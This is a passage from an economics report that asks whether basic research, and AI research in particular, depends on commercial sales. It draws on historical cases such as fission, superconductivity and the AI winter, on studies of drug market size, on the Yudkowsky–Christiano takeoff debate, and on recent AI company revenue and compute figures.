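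Other choices in the studies' design must explain the rest of the difference in their results. The Hindsight teams kept counting events while engineers developed the weapon, a stage that produces many small technical solutions, whereas TRACES counted events only until the innovation first appeared. For one of the Minuteman missiles, about 60 per cent of the Hindsight events came after development had begun. Hindsight also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than an improved torpedo component. The two studies covered different kinds of innovation, such as missiles in Hindsight and the contraceptive pill in TRACES.

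The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering was more careful than many who later quoted its numbers. It warned in its report that the study had not examined the role of basic science, and remarked that people ignorant of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Engineers also used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations throughout, which they had learned as students, but the study's method could not count this use.

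Both studies examined how much products owe to science, not whether sales speed science up. But Hindsight's results bear on the claim that research needs no customers. The Pentagon was the customer for these weapons, and 61 per cent of the events were aimed at a specific requirement of a weapon system. More than 85 per cent of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Since the sample contains only ideas that ended up in weapons, it must exaggerate how often research begins with a buyer's need. The most widely used scientific work, on subjects such as information theory and transistors, was mostly independent of any particular weapon, although the people who guided it knew the engineers' problems well.

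### Who pays in the meantime

When research takes a long time to become useful, it depends on funders who are willing to wait. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a research contribution he made forty years ago that took about thirty years to start becoming practical and now helps guide drones and agricultural robots. He concludes that research needs sustained, steady funding. The third premise is that people who are not customers can provide such funding, and nuclear fission is the most dramatic example.

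In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery. The American government had spent about $2 billion, then an enormous sum. Nobody had yet sold any nuclear power, and Britain opened the first full-scale nuclear power station to supply a public grid only in 1956.

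This is good evidence that a sufficiently rich and frightened state can replace customers as a source of funding. In the 2021 debate, Christiano pointed out that the United States accounted for roughly 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions, and that the bomb took only a couple of per cent of that kind of spending. Shulman similarly argued that other powers could have bet more on nuclear weapons, but the United States had more to spend and so could place more bets. The money came from taxes and borrowing in a large commercial economy. Much of the engineering came from companies such as DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford and had learned to build chemical plants through its commercial business.

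The Manhattan Project is better evidence of how quickly a government can turn a discovery into a device than of how discoveries are made. Discovering fission took only a few scientists and equipment that fitted on a table. Most of the project's $2 billion went on factories to enrich uranium and make plutonium, which in this report's terms is closer to productionisation than to basic research. Physicists did learn a lot along the way, including the existence and properties of plutonium.

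Superconductivity is a better test because its most important discoveries are spread over 75 years. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, at the University of Leiden, found that mercury loses all electrical resistance at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. For half a century almost nobody could make money from this, yet physicists kept studying it. In 1933 they found that superconductors expel magnetic fields, and in 1957 they produced a theory of why the resistance disappears. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose slowly to 23 degrees above absolute zero in 1973, then stayed there for 13 years.

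Superconductors finally had a good market by the early 1980s, because hospital MRI scanners need superconducting magnets, but the next big discovery had nothing to do with that market. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at over 30 degrees above absolute zero in a ceramic, a class of material that most specialists had ignored. Early in 1987 groups in Texas and Alabama reached 93 degrees with a related ceramic, which was warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. That March, physicists at a meeting in New York presented new results until the early hours of the morning. By 1993 the record was about 133 degrees.

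Bednorz and Müller would probably have made their discovery at the same time even if a government had taxed scanner magnets heavily in 1980, because their work did not depend on sales of superconductors. But IBM paid them out of its income from computers, and it cut back its physics research when its computer business made heavy losses in the early 1990s. The example therefore has the same limitation as DeepMind's Go program, in that the research benefited from a company's sales of other products.

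The rush that followed is harder to interpret. Many laboratories could afford to join in, since the experiments needed little more than common oxides, a furnace and a way to cool the sample. Newspapers and politicians promised loss-free power lines and levitating trains, and President Reagan spoke at a conference on commercial applications in July 1987. Hopes of profit may well have drawn in researchers and money, but sales cannot have done so, because the new ceramics had hardly any for years. The record temperature for superconductivity rose fastest when the market was close to zero, which counts against any simple theory that discovery follows revenue.

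Of the three kinds of funder, private investors provide the weakest evidence for independence. A state at war or a wealthy patron may fund research for reasons unrelated to sales, but speculative investors fund it because they expect sales later. The research they fund can continue without current revenue, but it still depends on expected revenue.

### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute now called MIRI and has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, is an unusually forceful advocate of the fourth premise. In September 2021 he worked through an essay by Christiano on how suddenly AI would change the world, and their published exchange is largely an argument about whether laboratories or markets come first.

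In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports Christiano's forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so on this view AI would visibly transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky instead expected economic growth to stay on trend until an AI became capable enough to bypass the economy.

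Yudkowsky gave two main reasons. First, GDP adds up an enormous number of things, and producing them involves many stages that can each become a bottleneck, so a great improvement at one stage raises the total only a little. Second, institutions are slow. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so an AI that did the design work in an hour would barely shorten the delay. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky seriously thought that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because governments can keep the car off the road through regulation but cannot prevent a catastrophe that way. Research would continue in the meantime, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype far more advanced than anything a company could yet sell.

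Christiano answered that innovations start small and become industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and aviation became an industry in the process. He thought deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was already well into this process, with big surprises becoming rarer and new methods increasingly giving the same benefit as a modest increase in model size. He accepted that nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's picture better than almost any other technology, but he found few others like them.

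If Christiano is right, basic research does not stay far ahead of commercialisation for long, because a technology attracts the people and money needed to improve it as it becomes useful, and a useful technology sells. This makes it likely that research depends on commercialisation but does not prove it, since research and revenue could both rise for the reasons given earlier, such as cheaper chips.

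Shulman disagreed that regulation would prevent AI from having much economic effect. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already permitted robotic factories. Warehouses faced little regulation, and the limit on Amazon's was the quality of the robots' software. Software was worth nearly half a trillion dollars, and its development was almost entirely unregulated. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and so serve more people. Regulators had been eager to permit any self-driving cars that were about as safe as human drivers, and Waymo's still seemed to fall short.

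Yudkowsky objected that this didn't specify how much would go wrong. He said people could already have built new cities with fenced roads for self-driving cars that handled 99 per cent of situations, but nobody had. Shulman replied that historical growth figures already include a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI would still be a very large technology after allowing for it. He predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get real value from them. Yudkowsky found that plausible, but thought the profitable uses might stay at the fringes of the economy.

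Shulman and Christiano have done better on sales. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. In September, Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, put it at nearly $70 billion. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported over $65 billion for OpenAI's main rival at the end of July. These figures are unaudited, and the two largest come from anonymous sources. But even if they are too high by half, regulation has plainly not prevented companies from selling a great deal of AI within five years of the debate.

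GDP has so far been much less informative. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put world growth at 3.2 per cent for that year, far below 19 per cent. Yudkowsky expected this, but Christiano's forecast also allows for years of ordinary growth before the four-year doubling begins. The two companies' reported revenues total about $135 billion, just over 0.1 per cent of a world economy of about $117 trillion. Growth figures can hardly distinguish between the two views while AI is such a small part of the economy.

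A tenth of 1 per cent of world output is still a lot of money for a laboratory. Even if Yudkowsky is right about GDP until the very end, research could depend heavily on sales too small to show up in national accounts. Laboratories could live on sales to software companies and office workers even if hospitals and transport regulators delayed AI for decades. If a government stopped those sales too, the delay in deployment would shrink laboratories' budgets, unless a state, a patron or a patient investor made up the difference.

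## AI research after its markets collapsed, 1987 to 2012

The first large market for AI products collapsed in the late 1980s, and for about two decades few investors wanted anything called AI. Researchers still produced several of the methods behind today's systems during those years. This looks like good evidence that basic research does not depend on AI sales, although governments cut their spending on AI at about the same time, and much of the money behind the discoveries came from companies and donors who had earned it by selling other things.

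### The expert-systems boom

The products were mostly *expert systems*. An expert system held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if–then rules, and a separate program applied them to each new case. The most famous, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into factory specifications. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reports that XCON began with 480 rules and that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985.

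Many expert systems ran on *Lisp machines*, workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. In 1980 a group drawn mainly from MIT's AI laboratory founded Symbolics, which became the leading manufacturer. By May 1986 it had 880 employees, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that its half-yearly revenue had risen 73 per cent to $51.6 million. The decline began within months. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, a case study of the company, give these figures:

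| Fiscal year | Product revenue | Service revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

In January 1988 Symbolics announced that it would lay off about 10 per cent of its remaining 730 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Its smaller rival Lisp Machines Inc. had already gone bankrupt.

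Symbolics lost sales partly because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun improved faster and cost far less. Expert systems also disappointed buyers because they gave unreliable answers outside a narrow subject and needed people to keep their rules up to date. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came out of similar laboratories at about the same time and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. So the problem was with expert systems in particular, not with selling academic software.

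AI conferences also shrank. About 5,100 people attended the main American AI conference in 1986, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Haigh reports in a second *Communications of the ACM* column, *Between the Booms*, that combined attendance fell sharply after that year, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. But attendance is a poor measure of research, because the 1986 meeting was also a trade fair with 110 exhibitors, and many of the people who stopped coming had probably come to buy or sell. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

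### Cuts in government spending

The American government had its own reasons for spending less. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which added about $1 billion to computing research funding over ten years. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. Speech recognition went well, but much of the rest disappointed. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money towards faster machines for numerical work. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed to the fall in spending.

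The order of events suggests that the commercial decline came first. Symbolics' fiscal year ended in the summer, so its product revenue had fallen by 19 per cent some months before DARPA gave up on the vehicle. But some of this apparently commercial decline was a fall in government demand. Senator writes that research laboratories bought most of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s, and many of those laboratories lived on public grants. Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics' lost revenue to the end of "Star Wars", Reagan's missile-defence programme, which had paid for expert systems that ran on its machines. The programme survived until 1993, so reduced spending is a likelier cause than its end.

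The commercial failure may also have affected research grants. Senator argues that AI busts reduce research funding as well as investment, and that after this one funders favoured specific applications, such as image understanding, over more general approaches. Haigh agrees that grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Neither gives a total for the lost funding. If public funders were responding to the market, AI sales affected research even at universities with no commercial products.

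Companies and governments may also have reached the same conclusion separately, because both could see that expert systems did not work well enough. In that case the technology's failure caused both declines, and the timing does not show that lost sales led to lost grants. Haigh notes that in South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so a government could evidently keep funding AI while the American industry collapsed.

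### What researchers found, and who paid

Five discoveries from the following two decades matter most for judging whether basic research depends on commercialisation, because researchers throughout the field later used them or ideas taken from them.

| Date | Discovery | What it does | Who did the work, and who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | Search for the same small pattern everywhere in an image, so the network has far fewer numbers to learn | Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T |
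| 1989 | Q-learning | Learns by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring | Christopher Watkins, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge |
| 1992–1995 | Support-vector machines in their modern form | Separate two categories with the widest possible gap between them | Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues, mainly at Bell Laboratories |
| 1997 | Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Lets a network retain information over long sequences | Sepp Hochreiter in Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, with a grant from the German Research Foundation |
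| 2006 | Deep belief networks | Train a network of many layers one layer at a time | Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, with Canadian public grants and a British charity |

None of these researchers needed a healthy market for expert systems. AT&T paid for Bell Laboratories out of its telephone business. Vapnik had developed the first version of his method in 1960s Moscow, where the Soviet state paid for it and nobody could have sold it. Only Watkins and the LSTM researchers worked in the usual setting, a university or institute with modest support.

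The Canadian case is the best example of patient funding. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in 1987, partly, Haigh writes, because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in Star Wars. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity funded by government grants and donations, helped to recruit him. In 2004 it started a programme on neural networks under his direction, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural-network researcher, joined it. The programme was cheap because it mainly paid for meetings, students and some of the members' time, but it brought together people who had trouble interesting the rest of the field in their work. In 2006 Hinton's group published its paper on deep belief networks.

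Research in this period generally needed little money. LeCun's 1989 network learned from 7,291 images of handwritten digits and took about three days to train on a single workstation. A doctoral grant or a small part of a corporate research budget could cover that, but not the computing power that frontier laboratories now use. Research could therefore survive the loss of its market much more easily then than today.

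People at the time did not regard these as years of great discovery. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Judea Pearl won it in 2011 for work on reasoning with probabilities, much of which he had published by 1988. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won it in 2018, largely for work they had done while neural networks were unfashionable. Because these awards came so long after the work, anyone who counted prizes in 2010 would have concluded that AI research had slumped along with the market.

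### Neural networks that read cheques

One of these discoveries became a commercial success but did not set off a wave of research. In the mid-1980s Bell Laboratories began to work on recognising handwritten digits, using examples from the United States Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. LeCun's group developed a series of convolutional networks for the task, known as LeNet. After successful field trials, NCR, a manufacturer of banking equipment, built the technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues wrote that their system was reading several million cheques a day.

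Neural networks attracted some interest in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s, despite earlier commercial success. This suggests that commercial success does not automatically speed up research.

Part of the reason is that the revenue did not go to the researchers. AT&T bought NCR in 1991 but split into three companies in 1996. NCR kept the cheque machines, while LeCun's group stayed with AT&T, which no longer had much reason to care how well the machines sold.

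Neural networks also had a strong competitor in support-vector machines, which came from the same laboratory. In a 1998 comparison by LeCun and his colleagues, the best support-vector machine and LeNet-5, a later version of the network, each misread about 0.8 per cent of digits in a standard test. Support-vector machines also had a clearer mathematical theory and needed less trial and error to train, so a researcher who looked only at digits had no strong reason to prefer neural networks. The advantage of neural networks appeared in harder tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. Those tasks needed far more computing power and labelled data than most groups had, and selling cheque readers did not provide either.

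LeNet is therefore evidence against the idea that every successful product speeds up research. It doesn't show that sales never do, since the cheque business had lost its connection to the laboratory before its profits could affect research there. It is also weak evidence that researchers work without regard to customers, because the Postal Service supplied both the problem and the examples.

### Could the data show a slump?

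Douglas and Verstyuk found roughly constant growth in AI papers, patents and benchmark results, with no visible dip in the AI winters. This is the main statistical evidence that the collapse did little harm, but their early data are so sparse that only a large slump would show.

Of the 26 observations for publications, only about three can date from before 2000. If the number of papers had stopped growing for six years after 1987 and then resumed its normal pace of doubling every decade, the field would have published about a third fewer papers in 2000 than it otherwise would have (2^−0.6 ≈ 0.66). With one observation in 1990 and another in 2000, this shortfall would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A complete halt in growth throughout the 1990s would have left output at half the expected level, which would be easier to notice. The data are therefore some evidence against a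 long halt in growth, but not against a serious slowdown.

The benchmark data are worse for this purpose. Most come from a database whose earliest entries date from 1998 and whose first recorded improvement was in 2004. The separate series for image recognition and language start in 2010 or later. The chess data go back further but have only one observation per decade before 2000. Chess programs also had a separate market among hobbyists, who had no reason to stop buying them when expert systems failed.

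A further problem is that Douglas and Verstyuk measure computing power and staff for the whole American computing sector, and assume that AI's share of the computing power stays constant. Symbolics's loss of customers did not reduce either total. If AI lost staff or machines to other kinds of computing, the loss would appear only as a shortfall in papers and patents, and there are too few early observations to detect one. They also find that papers and patents mostly exceeded the model's predictions in the earlier period, which is not what one would expect after a disaster, though an earlier surge could have hidden a later fall.

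In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2017) use papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 to track machine learning separately from robotics and hand-written rules. Their preliminary analysis finds that learning research rose slowly and steadily outside the United States, while American researchers were less consistently committed to it until 2009 and then had to catch up. This could mean that the bust did more damage in the country where the boom had been biggest. But American AI departments had also favoured hand-written rules over neural networks for decades, which could explain the same pattern even if lost sales had no effect. In either case, work that stalls in one country may continue in another, so a national slump need not delay a discovery worldwide.

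### Commerce under other names

The strongest objection to treating these years as a test is that the market never disappeared completely. Companies often kept selling the technology but stopped calling it AI. Software firms sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and Oracle and its competitors added rule processing to their databases. Banks used neural networks to detect card fraud. Senator writes that in the 2000s Google, Facebook and Amazon used search and recommendation techniques that AI researchers had first developed.

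Speech recognition is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that basic AI research is independent of commercialisation, because IBM paid for a basic discovery during the supposed AI winter in the hope of selling more large computers. It had begun the work in the 1970s. Its researchers trained a statistical model to estimate which word was likely to follow another, instead of writing down the rules of English. Much of the training text came from legal documents that IBM had digitised while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, though it needed a large computer and a whole night for each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar methods to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language research. IBM did not regard the speech work as AI, so the failure of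 expert systems gave it no reason to stop.

Search and advertising later brought in far more money than expert systems had. Google's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, rose from about $0.4 billion in 2002 to about $38 billion in 2011. So machine learning in the broad sense was already very profitable when deep belief networks appeared. Little of that money seems to have reached neural-network researchers before about 2009, when Hinton took the new methods to Microsoft for a summer. Within months, he and two students matched the performance of a speech recogniser that the company had worked on for over a decade. The years from 1988 to about 2000 are therefore a better test of research without a strong market than the whole period to 2012, and they include four of the five discoveries in the table.

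The second objection is that many of the patrons had commercial fortunes. AT&T's came from telephone calls. The institute in Lugano where Schmidhuber worked owed its existence to Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian businessman who got rich from Cynar, an artichoke liqueur. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, the British charity that funded research on deep belief networks, got its money from the Sainsbury family's supermarkets. Like the money Google spent on DeepMind's Go program, these fortunes came from selling things other than AI. The objection therefore refutes the claim that AI research could do without commerce altogether, but it barely weakens the claim that the research did not depend on sales of AI.

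### The discoveries that nobody made

The table lists only successes, so it cannot show how many more there would have been with better funding. If the market's collapse delayed LSTM by three years, or led a doctoral student with a better idea to work at a bank, the table would look the same. It is also biased because it includes only methods that later became important.

Money might have helped, judging by the years after 2012. After AlexNet led companies to invest in neural networks, researchers produced generative adversarial networks and the attention mechanism in 2014, residual networks in 2015 and the transformer in 2017. Those are four widely used methods in about five years, compared with five in about seventeen years before. The comparison is rough because anyone could lengthen either list, and computing power had become much cheaper in the meantime.

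The price of computing limited what earlier funding could have achieved. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet cost about $1,000 together. If computing power per dollar improves 1.5 times a year, the same calculation would have needed roughly $290,000 of equipment in 1998 (1.5^14 ≈ 290). That was a lot for a university group but little for a large company or DARPA, so a patron who believed in neural networks might have brought the result forward by some years. The patron would also have had to collect and label over a million photographs, which was much harder before the web was full of them.

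But few funders believed in neural networks, and a longer boom in expert systems might not have changed that. American AI textbooks of the time ignored or dismissed the subject, and one standard text from 1983 did so in two sentences. Extra revenue would probably have paid for more people to write rules for expert systems. Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in the dominant methods after the crash made room for new ones, including robots that learned from their surroundings and programs that reasoned with probabilities. If he is right, the market's collapse harmed AI research by taking away money and helped it by weakening a commercial fashion, and we cannot tell from the five discoveries alone which effect was larger.

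## How expected sales fund research

A company usually pays for research years before it can sell anything based on the results, so its research budget depends on the sales it expects. If a software company comes to expect its market to be twice as large in 2030, an improvement to its product is worth about twice as much but costs the same to find. Projects that looked too expensive now look worthwhile, and the company hires researchers and buys compute to carry them out.

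Current sales can matter too, because money from investors and lenders often costs a company more than its own cash. A company that could raise money easily would fund every project that promised a profit, whatever its revenue that year. In practice, a good year pays for some projects that would otherwise have had to wait. It also makes managers and investors more optimistic about later years, so it is hard to tell whether a budget grew because of the extra cash or the optimism.

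A larger budget does not buy proportionally more research. When many companies compete for the same few specialists, some of the extra money goes into higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a significant part of the American government's extra spending on research and development (R&D) had gone into higher salaries for scientists and engineers. Extra researchers also usually bring a less than proportional rise in discoveries, as in the Jones equation.

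A rise in expected sales can have only a small effect on discoveries, even if every step between the two has an effect. Suppose each step passes on 70 per cent of the previous percentage increase. A 10 per cent rise in expected sales would then raise the research budget by 7 per cent, researchers and computing power by 4.9 per cent, and discoveries by about 3.4 per cent.

### Horseshoes and railways

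The best-known evidence that inventors respond to demand comes from the American economist Jacob Schmookler, who counted patents spanning more than a century. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) he found that patents on railway equipment rose and fell with the railways' spending on it, and that spending usually changed direction first. Industries that bought more equipment also had more patents on it, roughly in proportion. Horseshoe patents increased through the nineteenth century and dwindled once cars began to replace horses.

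Schmookler also studied the histories of more than 900 important inventions in farming, railways, oil refining and papermaking. For most, he could not establish what had prompted the inventor. Where he could, it was usually a chance to make or save money, and he found no case in which a scientific discovery had prompted the invention.

This is good evidence about inventions like the horseshoe, which need little new science, but weak evidence about basic discovery. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a better locomotive gives railways a reason to spend more. Spending usually changed direction before patenting did, which counts against this explanation, but a promising technology can attract investment before inventors have finished patenting the improvements.

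David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg made the best-known attack on demand pull in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). They mainly criticised later studies, including Hindsight and TRACES, that people had cited as proof that demand drives innovation. One of these studies covered 567 innovations in American companies and attributed about three-quarters of them to demand, but it counted almost any need as demand, including a factory's need to cut its own costs. Mowery and Rosenberg objected that every successful product meets some need. People have always needed far more than anyone could supply, so need cannot explain why a product appeared when it did.

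Rosenberg gave a medical example in 1974. Sick people wanted effective treatments for centuries and would have paid for them, but doctors could do little about infections until scientists discovered that bacteria caused many of them. He and Mowery later concluded that innovation requires both demand and technical opportunity. To show that demand affects research, one would have to find a case where people became willing to buy more for reasons unrelated to the technology, and check whether researchers responded.

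### Natural experiments in medicine

Such cases occur in medicine, because an ageing population or a new insurance rule changes how much people will spend on a drug without changing the science behind it. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom. As this large generation aged between 1970 and 2000, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. They used the ages and incomes of each drug category's users to estimate how much its market had changed, then compared that change with the number of new drugs approved.

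In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected manufacturers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65, began to pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared these vaccines with vaccines against other infectious diseases.

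*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) makes a worldwide estimate using data from 14 countries. It uses changes in population, deaths and national income to isolate the part of drug sales that new drugs did not themselves create.

*Market Size and Research*, a working paper by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), studies scientific research directly. In 2006 Medicare began to cover prescription drugs that patients take at home, under a programme called Part D. This enlarged the drug market most for diseases of old age. The paper compares 129 groups of diseases by the share of their drug market made up of Medicare patients. The percentages in the last row of the table are for a one-standard-deviation increase in this share, which is a typical difference between diseases.

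| Study | What changed the market | Effect on trials and products | Effect on earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing, 1970–2000 | About 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs for a 1 per cent larger potential market | No significant link between patents and the American market, but a link with the market in rich countries as a whole |
| Finkelstein | Vaccine policies of 1986, 1991 and 1993 | 2.5 times as many new clinical trials | No detectable change in animal trials or patents |
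| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income, 1997–2007 | 0.23 per cent more new drugs for 1 per cent higher expected sales | Not measured |
| Byrski and colleagues | Medicare drug coverage from 2006 | 20.2 per cent more drug development | 6.9 per cent more scientific papers, not statistically significant |

The estimates of 4 and 0.23 differ partly because they measure market size differently. Acemoglu and Linn measured a potential market based only on the numbers and incomes of likely users. A 1 per cent rise in this potential market went with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual sales, so the number of new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales. The estimate by Dubois and colleagues is still much lower. It implies that doubling expected sales would bring only about 17 per cent more new drugs (2^0.23 ≈ 1.17). They suggest that this is because competition lowers the profit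 on each drug as a market grows, companies duplicate each other's research, and the easiest ideas run out.

Vaccine makers started the extra trials within about a year, which is too soon for new science to have produced the vaccines. Finkelstein infers that they already had vaccines "on the shelf" that had passed animal tests but had not seemed worth selling. An earlier version of her paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes the extra trials as the "commercialization of existing technology". She tentatively credits the Medicare policy with a nasal-spray flu vaccine approved in 2003, the first new flu vaccine in America since 1978. Hunein Maassab of the University of Michigan began developing its weakened virus in the 1960s.

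She did not detect an effect on earlier research, but this is weak evidence that there was none. She estimates that the policies led companies to file about 0.2 extra patents per disease per year, which would be a large effect, since the average for all diseases was only about 0.3. However, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, and a different statistical model mostly gave small negative estimates.

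Byrski and colleagues had much more data on research. They compared Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects Medicare patients, with inflammatory skin diseases, which mostly do not. After Congress approved the new coverage, the number of drug candidates for Alzheimer's rose from about 20 to 60, but the number of papers on the disease kept growing in parallel with the number on skin diseases. Across all the diseases, company scientists published more in response to a larger market, but the increase was in papers connected to clinical trials and products. Their more basic papers and the output of universities did not clearly increase.

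Sales expectations seem to influence companies' research budgets. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Blume-Kohout and Sood) found that companies specialising in drugs for older people raised their R&D spending after the law passed. More patients are not enough by themselves. *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern, 2021) found no response when American states extended Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, possibly because it pays little for drugs. China cut drug prices but widened insurance coverage enough to enlarge the market. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which also measured trials, found 0.56 more per disease per year.

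None of these studies measures the overall rate of discovery well, because they mostly compare diseases with one another. If a company moved its researchers from skin diseases to Alzheimer's, the comparison would show an increase even though the total had not changed. But if it spent its new profits on general cell biology, research on all diseases would benefit equally, and the comparison would not detect the gain.

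### Why companies hold back from basic research

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies will spend less on basic research than would be worthwhile for society, because a company captures only a small part of the value of a basic discovery. Nobody can predict where the discovery will be useful, and much of the benefit goes to companies in other industries. Nelson thought large companies with many kinds of product were most likely to be exceptions, because they had a better chance of using whatever they discovered. He gave the example of Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers's fundamental research on large molecules led to nylon.

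Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Research is also risky, and the companies doing it cannot easily insure against failure. Arrow concluded that private companies would invest too little in research and that the shortfall would be greatest in basic research.

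If companies gain little from basic discoveries, higher sales give them little reason to look for more. They still have some reason, because a company that captures a tenth of a discovery's value gains more when the total value doubles. But the weak incentive explains why a drug company might respond to a larger market by testing an old vaccine rather than by studying immunology.

Medicine also has public funding for basic research. Dubois and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research in 2004, while members of the drug industry's main trade association spent about $40 billion. A university biologist with a public grant has no particular reason to respond to drug sales.

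AI differs in both respects. Companies that sell AI do much of the frontier research themselves, so sales fund research more directly. A large AI company can also profit from a general discovery that it can't keep to itself. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on computing and its researchers find a way to do the same work with 10 per cent less. The company saves up to $1 billion a year even if every competitor copies the method, and a company twice the size would save twice as much.

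Nelson's problem remains, though. Google funded and published the research that produced the transformer, and OpenAI then used the design for ChatGPT, which became a competitor to Google. Still, the medical evidence probably understates how much basic AI research responds to sales.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

The latest revenue figures, nearly $70 billion for OpenAI and over $65 billion for Anthropic, are annualised as well as unaudited and anonymously sourced. Annualised usually means that a recent month's sales have been multiplied by twelve. If OpenAI's annualised revenue grew at a steady rate from $20 billion at the start of the year to $70 billion at the end of September, the company took in about $30 billion over those nine months. Much of that went on serving customers, so less was left for research.

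Investors provide money on a similar scale. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* that OpenAI's latest fundraising target was $30 billion or more. The deal was still under discussion, and its terms may change. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

OpenAI does not publish full accounts of its computing costs. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue that year was about $6 billion, so sales cannot have covered its computing bill, and investors must have paid for much of the research.

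Cunningham and colleagues also cite You's estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and training compute went into the final training of released models, while about 90 per cent went on experiments and other training runs. Researchers find new methods through experiments, so most of this spending could in principle have contributed to basic discovery. But the 90 per cent also includes failed runs and routine tests of the next product, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it went on new ideas.

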